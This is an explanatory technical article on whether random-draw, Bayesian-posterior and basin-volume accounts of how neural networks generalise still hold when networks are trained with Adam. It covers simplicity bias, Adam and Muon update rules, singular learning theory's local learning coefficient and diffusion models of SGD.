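# Do Bayesian-posterior and basin-volume accounts of neural network training hold for networks trained with Adam?

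## What it means to call a trained network a random sample, and what Adam does to a gradient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and searches for ones that give low error on a set of examples. At each step, the optimizer (the algorithm that runs the search) computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error, or loss, would rise as each weight increased. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and takes a step proportional to it. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), also uses batch gradients but rescales them separately for each weight before taking a step.

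Modern networks are usually overparameterised: they have many more weights than training examples, and can fit their data in many ways. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. If it is trained on 64 of the combinations, up to 2⁶⁴ functions fit every training example but differ on the other 64. Large image classifiers have the same freedom. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a standard image set random labels, and SGD still reached zero training error with only moderately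 more computation. A network that can fit random labels could also fit the true labels in a way that fails on new pictures. In practice it mostly doesn't, so something must favour some fits over others.

One family of explanations of why neural networks generalise treats the trained network as a random draw from all the weights that fit the data. If functions that generalise well fill most of that space, a random draw will nearly always land on one, even if the optimizer has no bias of its own towards them. Researchers dispute whether training with Adam resembles such a draw. The dispute also bears on some arguments about the goals of trained AI systems, which count the goals that would fit the training data, or rank them by simplicity, and infer which one training will produce. That inference depends on how training selects among the goals that fit, and the random-draw account is one possible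 description of that selection.

### Three probabilities

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights θ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with those weights. Mingard and colleagues use it to define three probabilities. They identify a function by its predictions on a fixed set of test inputs, so if the network sorts 100 test images into two classes, its function is a string of 100 zeros and ones.

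The *function prior* is the chance that an untrained network computes f when its weights come from the initialisation distribution $P_{par}$:

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta=f]\,P_{par}(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the probability of all weights that give f. The *Bayesian posterior over functions* keeps only the functions that fit the training set S and rescales them to sum to one:

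$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(S\mid f)$ is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise, and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The *optimizer distribution* is the chance that training ends at f:

$$P_{OPT}(f\mid S)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_{\theta_{end}}=f]\;P_{OPT}(\theta_{end}\mid\theta_{start},S)\;\tilde P_{par}(\theta_{start})\;d\theta_{start}\,d\theta_{end}$$

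In words: draw starting weights at random, run the optimizer until it makes no training errors, record the function, and repeat.

Suppose random weights fit a training set once in a million draws, and three functions A, B and C account for 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the weights that fit. Then P(A) is 0.9 in a million, P(B) 0.09 in a million and P(C) 0.01 in a million. Dividing each by P(S), the one-in-a-million chance of fitting the training set, gives posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The optimizer behaves like a random sampler if a thousand training runs produce A about 900 times, B about 90 times and C about 10 times, but not if they produce A 300 times and B 690 times.

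The formulas for $P(f)$ and $P_B$ do not include the optimizer, so replacing SGD with Adam can change only $P_{OPT}$.

### Basin volume and basin of attraction

In the toy case, 999,999 of every million starting points lie outside the fitting region. The optimizer distribution depends on where training moves these points, while the posterior depends on the size of the regions where training can end.

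*Basin volume* is the size of a low-loss region of weight space. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting weights from which training ends in that region. The region is like a lake, and the basin of attraction is like its catchment. Large lakes often have large catchments, but the definitions don't guarantee it. For example, a network might have a single weight between 0 and 10, with zero loss from 1 to 3 and from 8 to 8.5, and a ridge at 4 between the two stretches. A random draw from the zero-loss weights lands in the wide stretch 80 per cent of the time. If training starts at a uniformly random weight and moves downhill in small steps, every run that starts below 4 ends in the wide stretch and every run that starts above 4 ends in the narrow one. The narrow stretch is therefore where 60 per cent of runs end, although it has only a fifth of the zero-loss volume.

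Authors use the word "basin" both for the whole region that flows towards low loss and for the low-loss points alone. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reserve it in a footnote for the whole region, but they cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues that uses it for the low-loss points. The volume of a region also depends on the choice of measure. Some weights have no effect on behaviour, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every picture, and a region that extends without limit in such a direction has infinite plain volume. Scherlis and Belrose therefore also weight volume by the initialisation distribution, which keeps it finite and turns it into a probability.

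### How much the random-draw account claims

People who say that training "samples" networks may mean different things. In the strict sense, they mean that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, with probability density proportional to $\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$, where ρ is the prior over weights and L is the loss. Scherlis and Belrose describe this version of the claim and think it is likely false for real networks. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with carefully tuned added noise, samples from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary SGD fails to do so even within a single valley of the loss if the valley curves more steeply in some directions than in others.

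They find it more realistic to apply the claim only between separate regions: training ends in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to that region's volume under the prior, and may favour some spots over others within it. If A, B and C each occupied one region, the 90, 9 and 1 per cent would still hold. (Singular learning theory works with a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast such a region shrinks as the loss tolerance falls.)

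A still weaker claim is only that the chance of reaching a function rises with its volume. Outcomes of 70, 25 and 5 per cent would be compatible with it. Mingard and colleagues defend something close to this. They call the posterior the "first order determinant" of where SGD ends and allow for second-order differences that depend on settings such as batch size and optimizer. They also find that posterior probabilities can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. An optimizer that made one function a million times more likely would barely narrow a gap of that size, but it could easily reverse the order of A and B, which differ by a factor of ten.

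The versions also support different conclusions. To derive a numerical bound on a network's expected error on new data, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume, in what they call informal terms, that SGD samples the zero-error weights close to uniformly. They add that large differences in volume would probably still matter if the assumption failed. Evidence against near-uniform sampling would therefore undermine the bound, but not the looser claim that large differences in volume matter.

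Scherlis and Belrose mean their hypothesis to cover Adam as well as SGD. They also suggest that adaptive optimizers reduce the advantage simple functions get from their larger volume. The reason to suspect Adam in particular is its update rule.

### One step of Adam

Write $g_t$ for the batch gradient at step t. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (the first moment, m) and one of its square (the second moment, v):

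$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and so come out too small in the early steps. Adam corrects for this by dividing:

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Then it moves the weights:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Kingma and Ba recommend a step size α of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The constant ε prevents division by zero and otherwise has little effect until gradients become about as small as ε.

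On the first step, two weights with gradients 10 and 0.1 have first moments of 1 and 0.01, which the correction turns back into 10 and 0.1. Their second moments are 0.1 and 0.00001, which become 100 and 0.01, with square roots 10 and 0.1. Adam divides 10 by 10 and 0.1 by 0.1, so both weights move by 0.001, to within one part in ten million. SGD with the same step size would move them by 0.01 and 0.0001.

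The two weights move equally far per step only while their gradients hold steady. If the gradient of the first weight flipped between +10 and −10 at every step, its root-mean-square would stay at 10 while its average stayed near zero, and the weight would soon move only about a twentieth as far per step. Kingma and Ba describe the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ as a signal-to-noise ratio for this reason. Scaling every gradient by the same constant doesn't change the update, apart from the effect of ε.

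A *preconditioner* is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step. Adam's is diagonal, with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$, and it changes during training. In the example, SGD's first step is almost exactly along the first axis, while Adam's is at 45 degrees to both axes. The two optimizers can therefore start at the same point and end up on different sides of a ridge. The low-loss regions stay where they are, but the set of starting points that lead to each one can change.

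### Weight decay

Developers usually add a pull towards zero on all weights. Under SGD there are two equivalent ways to do it: add a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights (L2 regularisation), or shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step (weight decay). Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the equivalence fails for any optimizer whose preconditioner treats coordinates differently. Under Adam the gradient of the penalty passes through the same division as everything else, so the weight with gradients around 10 feels roughly a hundredth of the pull on the weight with gradients around 0.1. Their variant, AdamW, takes the shrinkage out of the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form now in common use, with a typical λ of 0.1 for language models:

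$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}-\alpha\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

This matters for the Bayesian reading because an L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if the preconditioner were fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to an L2 penalty that is stronger on coordinates with large gradients. The corresponding Gaussian prior would be narrower in those coordinates, whereas the same decay under SGD implies a prior that is equally wide in every coordinate. Adam's preconditioner changes at every step, so this result can guide intuition but does not identify the prior for a real run.

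### Which optimizers developers use now

Developers still train some large models entirely with AdamW, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) both report training on 25 trillion tokens (word fragments) using AdamW with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) follows the Super model's recipe with a few adjustments.

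Adam is no longer the default everywhere. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) surveyed recent open mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. He found that most of the leading ones now train their weight matrices with an optimizer called Muon, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 switched most of its matrices from AdamW to a Muon variant partway through training. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using Muon as the primary optimizer throughout.

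Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. It accumulates a momentum matrix M from past gradients and factors it as $M=U\Sigma V^T$, where Σ holds the singular values, the strengths of M along its principal directions. It then steps along $UV^T$, which sets all those strengths to one. If M has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon steps equally far in both directions, much as Adam does. The two methods differ when the strong and weak directions do not line up with individual weights, because Adam can only rescale each weight separately. Computing the factorisation exactly would be slow, so *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) approximates it with ten rounds of matrix multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes Muon as preconditioned gradient descent and reports better results from giving each attention head (one of the parallel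 units that relate tokens to each other) its own preconditioner.

These models still use Adam for some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, uses AdamW for the tables that turn tokens into vectors, the layer that predicts the next token and various small parameters. A finding about Adam therefore applies directly to models like Nemotron 3, but only by analogy to the weight matrices trained with Muon. None of these reports covers the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

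## The view that the architecture decides and the optimizer hardly matters

The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and colleagues have argued since 2018 that a network's bias towards functions that generalise exists before training starts. The architecture (the arrangement of layers and the operations in them) fixes the parameter-function map, which determines the function each setting of the weights produces. Simple functions take up far more of weight space than complex ones, so almost any optimizer that fits the data should end up at a simple one. Adam and SGD would then differ only in minor ways. Damien Teney and colleagues reached a similar position by studying untrained networks, but they think the bias towards simplicity is much less universal.

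### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

The argument begins with the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of 128 zeros has a very short program. A typical string of 128 coin flips has none much shorter than the string itself. In 1974 Levin proved a *coding theorem* that links this length to probability, and Valle Pérez and colleagues use a later version of it that applies to many maps from inputs to outputs:

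$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K$ is a computable estimate of K, which is uncomputable, and a and b depend on the map but not on f.

The bound follows from a coding argument. Suppose random weights produce a function f once in a thousand draws. We can describe f by describing the network and adding a label of about log₂ 1000, or roughly 10, bits, using a code that gives common outputs short labels. If the network itself is easy to describe, every function that random weights often produce therefore has a short description, so a function without one must be rare.

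This is only an upper bound, so it keeps complex functions rare but does not make any simple function common. Mingard and colleagues point out that it holds even for a map that gives all functions the same probability. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real networks are biased toward simple functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the experiment on the network with seven yes-or-no inputs, sampling as many as 10¹⁰ random settings of its weights and counting the functions they produced. Some functions came up repeatedly. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10⁸ draws would be below one in 10²². *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) estimates the same prior from 10⁸ draws and notes that sampling is practical only because the prior is so uneven. The most probable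 functions are those that give the same answer to every input.

The frequencies fit Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}$$

The most common function should then account for about 1.1 per cent of draws and the tenth most common about 0.11 per cent. If the law holds for even the rarest functions, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The sample directly covers only the top ten or so of those orders, and the rest is extrapolated. The common functions were also simple on the Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild a function's string of 128 answers. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

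### From untrained networks to trained ones

Conditioning on the training data doesn't change how the functions that fit it rank in probability, since it divides each one's prior probability by the same P(S). But ranking simple functions above complex ones isn't enough for good generalisation, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of a single function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely in total because there are more of them.

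Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by deliberately weakening the bias toward simple functions. Most modern networks use ReLU or something similar as their activation function, the operation each unit applies to its summed input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the bias hardly changes with the size of the random weights. With tanh, which squashes every number to between −1 and 1, larger random weights weaken the bias. They compared ten-layer tanh networks whose initial weights had a spread of 1 or 8. At a spread of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability.

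They then trained both kinds of network with the same variant of SGD, from 1,000 random starts, until the networks made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A function picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training inputs would do no better than guessing on the rest. The group reports broadly the same behaviour with other optimizers.

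In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran a sharper test. They predicted how complex the trained functions would be without using any information about the optimizer. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs, for example, has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. They estimated this probability at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior for that level. The result closely matched the distribution of complexities that their SGD variant produced, for three target functions and both kinds of network.

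This is good evidence that the prior matters a great deal, at least in a small system, but weaker evidence that the optimizer doesn't. The prediction covers levels of complexity, not individual functions, so it could still match the results if an optimizer favoured some functions over others of equal complexity. Raising the spread of the initial weights also changes where training starts, which could cause some of the poor generalisation. The group found a similar decline on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but those problems were too large for the full calculation.

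The step from the posterior to the optimizer is a heuristic, and Mingard and colleagues present it as one, saying they would not expect the two to agree for an arbitrary learner. They argue that the differences in volume are so large that Adam could overturn the result only if it were biased toward complex functions nearly as strongly as the parameter-function map is biased against them. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to basins of attraction. They expect the sizes of these basins to be proportional to basin volumes to first order, with everything else about the search and the landscape entering at second order.

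### The arrival of the frequent

A common way to link training to the posterior is to treat SGD as approximate Langevin dynamics. Mingard and colleagues are wary of this because it may require very long runs, and they prefer an analogy from evolutionary biology that doesn't require the process to reach equilibrium.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated populations evolving under mutation and selection. Many genotypes (gene sequences) give the same phenotype (the resulting form), and a small minority of phenotypes account for most genotypes. The chance that a mutation produces a given phenotype was roughly proportional to the share of genotypes that code for it, so the waiting time until the phenotype first appears is roughly inversely proportional to that share. A phenotype with a million times as many genotypes as another tends to appear about a million times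 sooner. The population may settle on it before a fitter but rarer phenotype has appeared.

In this analogy, weights correspond to genotypes and functions to phenotypes. The biological evidence comes largely from RNA, whose molecules fold into shapes determined by their sequence. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the most common and rarest shapes differ in frequency by 10 orders of magnitude for sequences of length 20, and by an estimated 50 or more for length 100. Sampling sequences at random, without natural selection, predicts well how often the shapes occur in nature. So the outcomes of at least one complicated search, evolution, follow volume, even though it is very unlike a Langevin sampler.

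This matters for Adam, which isn't a Langevin sampler either. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their training runs as soon as training error reached zero, so their results depend on which function a run reaches first, which is what the analogy is about. But outcomes in the evolutionary model follow the frequencies of the phenotypes because mutations are random, whereas gradient steps are not, and Adam's preconditioner changes their direction. Nobody has shown that the proportionality carries over, and Mingard and colleagues say the analogy needs further exploration.

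### Two questions about generalisation

Mingard and colleagues' confidence that the optimizer is secondary also depends on the question. They separate why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to make a network that already generalises do better, and they put the choice of optimizer under the second question, along with batch size, learning rate and most other tuning.

This view is reasonable given how well trained networks generalise and how little the choice of optimizer changes that. Take a test set of 100 images in two classes. More than half of all the functions that fit the training data get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and only about 10⁻²³ per cent get three or fewer wrong. In one of the group's experiments on handwritten digits, networks trained with SGD got about two wrong on average. Differences between optimizers are tiny compared with this drop from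 50 errors to two. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite studies in which SGD and plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step, differed in generalisation by at most a few per cent. If training supplied the main bias towards functions that generalise, plain gradient descent would already have to contain most of it, and neither batch noise nor Adam's rescaling could be its source.

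All gradient methods might still share a helpful bias. The group replies that networks also generalise when their weights are found without a gradient method, and that Adam finds individual functions about as often as the posterior predicts.

A bias toward simplicity also helps only if the target is simple. Averaged over every possible target, all learners perform equally well, so the group has to assume that real data have structure. The philosophical essay *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses their work and stresses that a prior of this kind is an assumption about the world with no deeper justification. According to the essay, every learning method needs some such assumption, and the practical task is to understand which one a network makes.

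### Neural Redshift

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of a network produce the bias. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its share of high frequencies, the order of polynomial needed to represent it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

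Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations became far more complex as they got deeper or their weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, made complexity independent of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width had no effect. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also produced simple sequences when their weights were random, though changing their components could change this.

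The paper also describes a network with no bias towards low frequencies, whose weights are the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it doesn't generalise, so it is useless in practice. This strongly supports the architecture view, because the same kind of training gives a useful model with one parameter-function map and a useless one with another. Across architectures, the complexity of untrained networks also correlated strongly with that of trained ones.

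Teney and colleagues therefore reject the idea that neural networks are inherently biased towards simplicity. They think that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, and that researchers have settled on components for which this level is low. It can be too low for tasks such as modular arithmetic, on which some of their architectures with a bias towards complexity did better. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) goes further by learning a new activation function for each dataset, and identifies tasks on which ReLU's bias is not the best.

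Two of their observations suggest that the optimizer could still matter. Where complexity depends on the size of the weights, an optimizer that makes the weights grow more could shift a network towards more complex functions, although ReLU and layer normalisation should limit this. They also note that gradient descent can find complex functions whose weights need such precise adjustment that random sampling would almost never find them. How closely a trained network follows the prior must then depend partly on how far it has to depart from simple functions to fit the data.

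### Functions with similar volumes

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by giving random labels to 20 per cent of the training images of digits, which makes the functions that fit the data more complex and their volumes less unequal. The agreement between training and posterior became much looser. Functions found by both methods held 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability but only 24.3 per cent of the optimizer's. Training still found almost all the high-volume functions, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that the Bayesian sample never contained. Its average test error was 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for Bayesian sampling. The figure's caption calls the optimizer SGD in one place and Adam in another, so the result doesn't separate the two. The looser agreement is consistent with the heuristic but also shows its limit, because the optimizer matters more as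 the volumes become more equal.

Some functions can have similar volumes even when volumes vary enormously across all functions. In the experiment on clean digits, a few tens of functions out of about 10³⁰ made up 90 per cent of the probability, both for SGD and for the posterior. The argument from large differences in volume explains why training lands somewhere in that small group, but not which function in the group Adam will favour.

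A "function" in these experiments is also only a list of answers on about 100 test inputs. Networks that give the same answers can behave differently on all other inputs, and the volume of a list is the sum of the volumes of these different behaviours. An optimizer could therefore favour one of these behaviours over another without changing any of the measurements. The 2023 version of the Occam's razor paper allows that SGD may add useful biases of its own. It also says that the group's methods are unlikely to explain the benefits of feature learning, in which a network reshapes its internal representation of the data during training. The Gaussian processes that the group uses to approximate the posterior do not learn features.

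## The view that the geometry of low-loss regions decides

Other researchers start from a single trained network and study the size of the low-loss region around it in weight space, rather than adding up the volume of all the weights that give the same test answers. This lets them compare two networks that agree on every test image but compute their answers differently. Researchers in singular learning theory measure how fast the region shrinks as the maximum allowed loss decreases, while Scherlis and Belrose measure the region's size.

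### The local learning coefficient

Let w* be a set of weights at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that, for a wide class of models, this volume shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}\qquad(\varepsilon\to 0)$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. The multiplicity m, a whole number, contributes a factor that changes much more slowly, and c is a constant. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) interpret λ as a number of bits. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, which leaves about a millionth of it if λ is 20 and about a trillionth if λ is 40.

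Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through two small examples. If the loss is w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions likewise has λ = d/2. The loss a²b² is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. For ε = 0.0001, the cross covers an area of about 0.22 within the square from −1 to 1, while the bowl a² + b² covers only 0.0003. Reducing ε to 0.000001 shrinks the bowl's area a hundredfold but the cross's only about sevenfold. The cross has λ = 1/2, half the bowl's value.

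Neural networks are more like the cross, because many settings of their weights compute the same function. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular, and their λ can be far below d/2.

### The free energy of a solution

A Bayesian learner gives each region of weight space a posterior probability. The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of that probability, before rescaling, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give Watanabe's formula for the neighbourhood of a solution:

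$$F_n=n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1)$$

Here n is the number of training examples, $L_n$ is the average training loss, and the last term is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Each extra 1/n of loss divides a weight setting's posterior density by e, so only weights with loss within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. Their volume shrinks as n grows and is roughly $V(1/n)\approx n^{-\lambda}$. The λ log n term is the negative logarithm of this volume.

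Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 20, while solution B fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.098, but has λ = 40. Keeping only the two main terms gives these free energies:

| Training examples | Solution A | Solution B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,348 | A |
| 100,000 | 10,230 | 10,261 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 100,276 | 98,553 | B |

The two are equal when 0.002n = 20 log n, at about n = 117,000. Below that, the posterior favours the solution with more room around it, and above that it favours the one that fits better. The crossing point is approximate, since a difference of 10 between the two remainders would move it by about 5,500 examples.

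If two regions have equal training loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ. With 100,000 examples, a gap of 20 in λ gives odds of about 10¹⁰⁰ to one in that region's favor. Wang and Murfet call this principle internal model selection.

### What Watanabe proved and what others conjecture

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, and its proof does not involve gradient descent. As Levine states it, the theorem assumes that the model can represent the true data distribution exactly, that the loss is real-analytic (a kind of smooth function), and that the variance of the loss satisfies a mild condition. Under these assumptions, as n grows, the free energy follows the formula and the expected error on new data approaches λ/n. This is the error of a prediction averaged over the whole posterior, not of one trained network.

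Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Edmund Lau and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent similarly tends to reach solutions with low λ. Wang and Murfet say the link between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and Levine calls it a central open question.

One of their reasons is the close match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the posterior. Another is that networks often learn in stages. Levine reports that estimates of λ jump at particular moments in training, as a network forms a new piece of internal structure. This resembles the worked case, in which more data moves the posterior from a simpler solution to a more complex one that fits better. Longer training may have the same effect. Exact results on staged learning exist for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Starting from suitable small weights, gradient descent learns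 the strongest relation between inputs and outputs first and then the weaker ones, and the loss falls in steps. Levine poses the open problem of showing that a version of λ rises as the loss falls. How to define that version is also unsettled, because the plateaus between steps are saddle points, where V(ε) does not shrink to zero.

Wang and Murfet also tested the conjecture by experiment. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested sequences of brackets, but left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify all the training data either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Most networks learned to count. The researchers then added examples that raised the estimated λ of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions. All 100 networks trained on the new data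 learned to count. Another set of examples, designed to raise λ for counting, instead lowered it for both kinds of solution, and more so for nesting. With these examples, more networks learned to check the nesting, and average accuracy on the left-out sequences rose from 31 to 50 per cent.

Both shifts went in the direction the conjecture predicts. But new examples also change the gradient at every step, so they could push training towards one rule for reasons unrelated to λ. The experiment varied the data but not the optimizer, so it can't show whether SGD and Adam would respond the same way.

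Levine also cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. But different approximations of the same rule can still end at different solutions.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a mechanism that would link SGD to the posterior. A particle in Brownian motion typically travels a distance proportional to the square root of time. Late in training, weights under SGD spread more slowly than this, and the paper compares the process to water seeping through soil. In the model, the low-loss weights are the pores, λ describes how their volume scales, and a second exponent, the spectral dimension $d_s$, describes how quickly SGD spreads into them. The distance travelled then grows as

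$$R(t)\sim t^{\,d_s/2\lambda}$$

With λ = 20 and $d_s$ = 10, the distance grows as the fourth root of time, so going twice as far takes 16 times as long, compared with four times as long under Brownian motion.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker then derive the stationary distribution within an area where λ is constant. With one scale factor set to 1, it is

$$p(w)\propto e^{-L(w)/D},\qquad D=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$$

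D is the diffusion coefficient, and ξ is the length scale at which the model averages out small irregularities. The Bayesian likelihood has the same form, $e^{-nL(w)}$. On this account, SGD samples from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power that depends on λ and $d_s$, and therefore on how easily SGD can reach the region.

The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate and noise that is about equally strong in every direction. The last assumption is the weakest. The proof justifies it by taking the learning rate to zero or the batch size to infinity. The noise vanishes in that limit, so a small constant approximates it with little absolute error, but the noise could still be many times stronger in steep directions than in flat ones.

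To test this, they trained 500 small networks with SGD to separate two interlocking crescents of points, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share with an approximate posterior. The raw shares differed, but after tempering with ξ = 0.5 they agreed almost exactly. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they chose ξ by checking which values brought the theoretical and observed distributions close together. They also started their Bayesian sampler from SGD's own solutions, so the test could not reveal regions that the posterior favours but SGD never reaches. They remark that D is larger where λ is small, but this holds only for ξ above 1. At ξ = 0.5, D is smaller where λ is small.

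The theory does not cover Adam. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that adaptive optimizers can have several spectral dimensions in one training run. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the distance the weights moved tracked λ closely under SGD but not under Adam. They suggest that Adam changes how distance works in weight space, and that λ belongs to the geometry SGD uses. It is plausible that Adam changes how distance works, but λ does not depend on how we measure distance, so it is not specific to SGD's geometry.

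### Why rescaling the weights leaves λ unchanged

Suppose we describe the weights with new coordinates u, where w = φ(u) and both φ and its inverse are smooth. Every network keeps its loss, and only the volumes change:

$$V_w(\varepsilon)=\int_{L(\varphi(u))<L^*+\varepsilon}\left|\det D\varphi(u)\right|du$$

The integral runs over a small neighbourhood of the solution, and L* is the loss there. The determinant is the factor by which φ stretches volume near u. Close to the solution it stays between two positive constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$, so

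$$c_1V_u(\varepsilon)\le V_w(\varepsilon)\le c_2V_u(\varepsilon)$$

Constant factors can't change an exponent, so both volumes shrink with the same λ. For example, the loss 100w² is below ε on an interval of length 0.2√ε. In the coordinate u = 10w, the loss is u² and the interval has length 2√ε. The second interval is ten times longer, but λ is 1/2 in both cases.

A fixed preconditioner P (symmetric, with positive eigenvalues) amounts to a change of coordinates like this. If the optimizer steps along −P∇L, we can write w = P^{1/2}u, and the update becomes

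$$u_{t+1}=u_t-\alpha\,\nabla_u L$$

Gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of the weights is ordinary gradient descent in stretched coordinates, and the stretching doesn't change any solution's λ. A proof that gradient descent favours low λ in any coordinates would therefore cover this case too.

It would not automatically cover Adam. Adam's preconditioner depends on recent gradients, so two runs can pass through the same weights with different preconditioners, and no single change of coordinates reproduces both. More basically, λ is a property of the loss near a solution, so a solution has the same λ whether we reach it with SGD or Adam. This does not imply that both optimizers are equally likely to reach it. λ would be just as invariant if we trained with an optimizer designed to seek high λ. In the diffusion model, Adam could still change $d_s$, and therefore where the weights travel.

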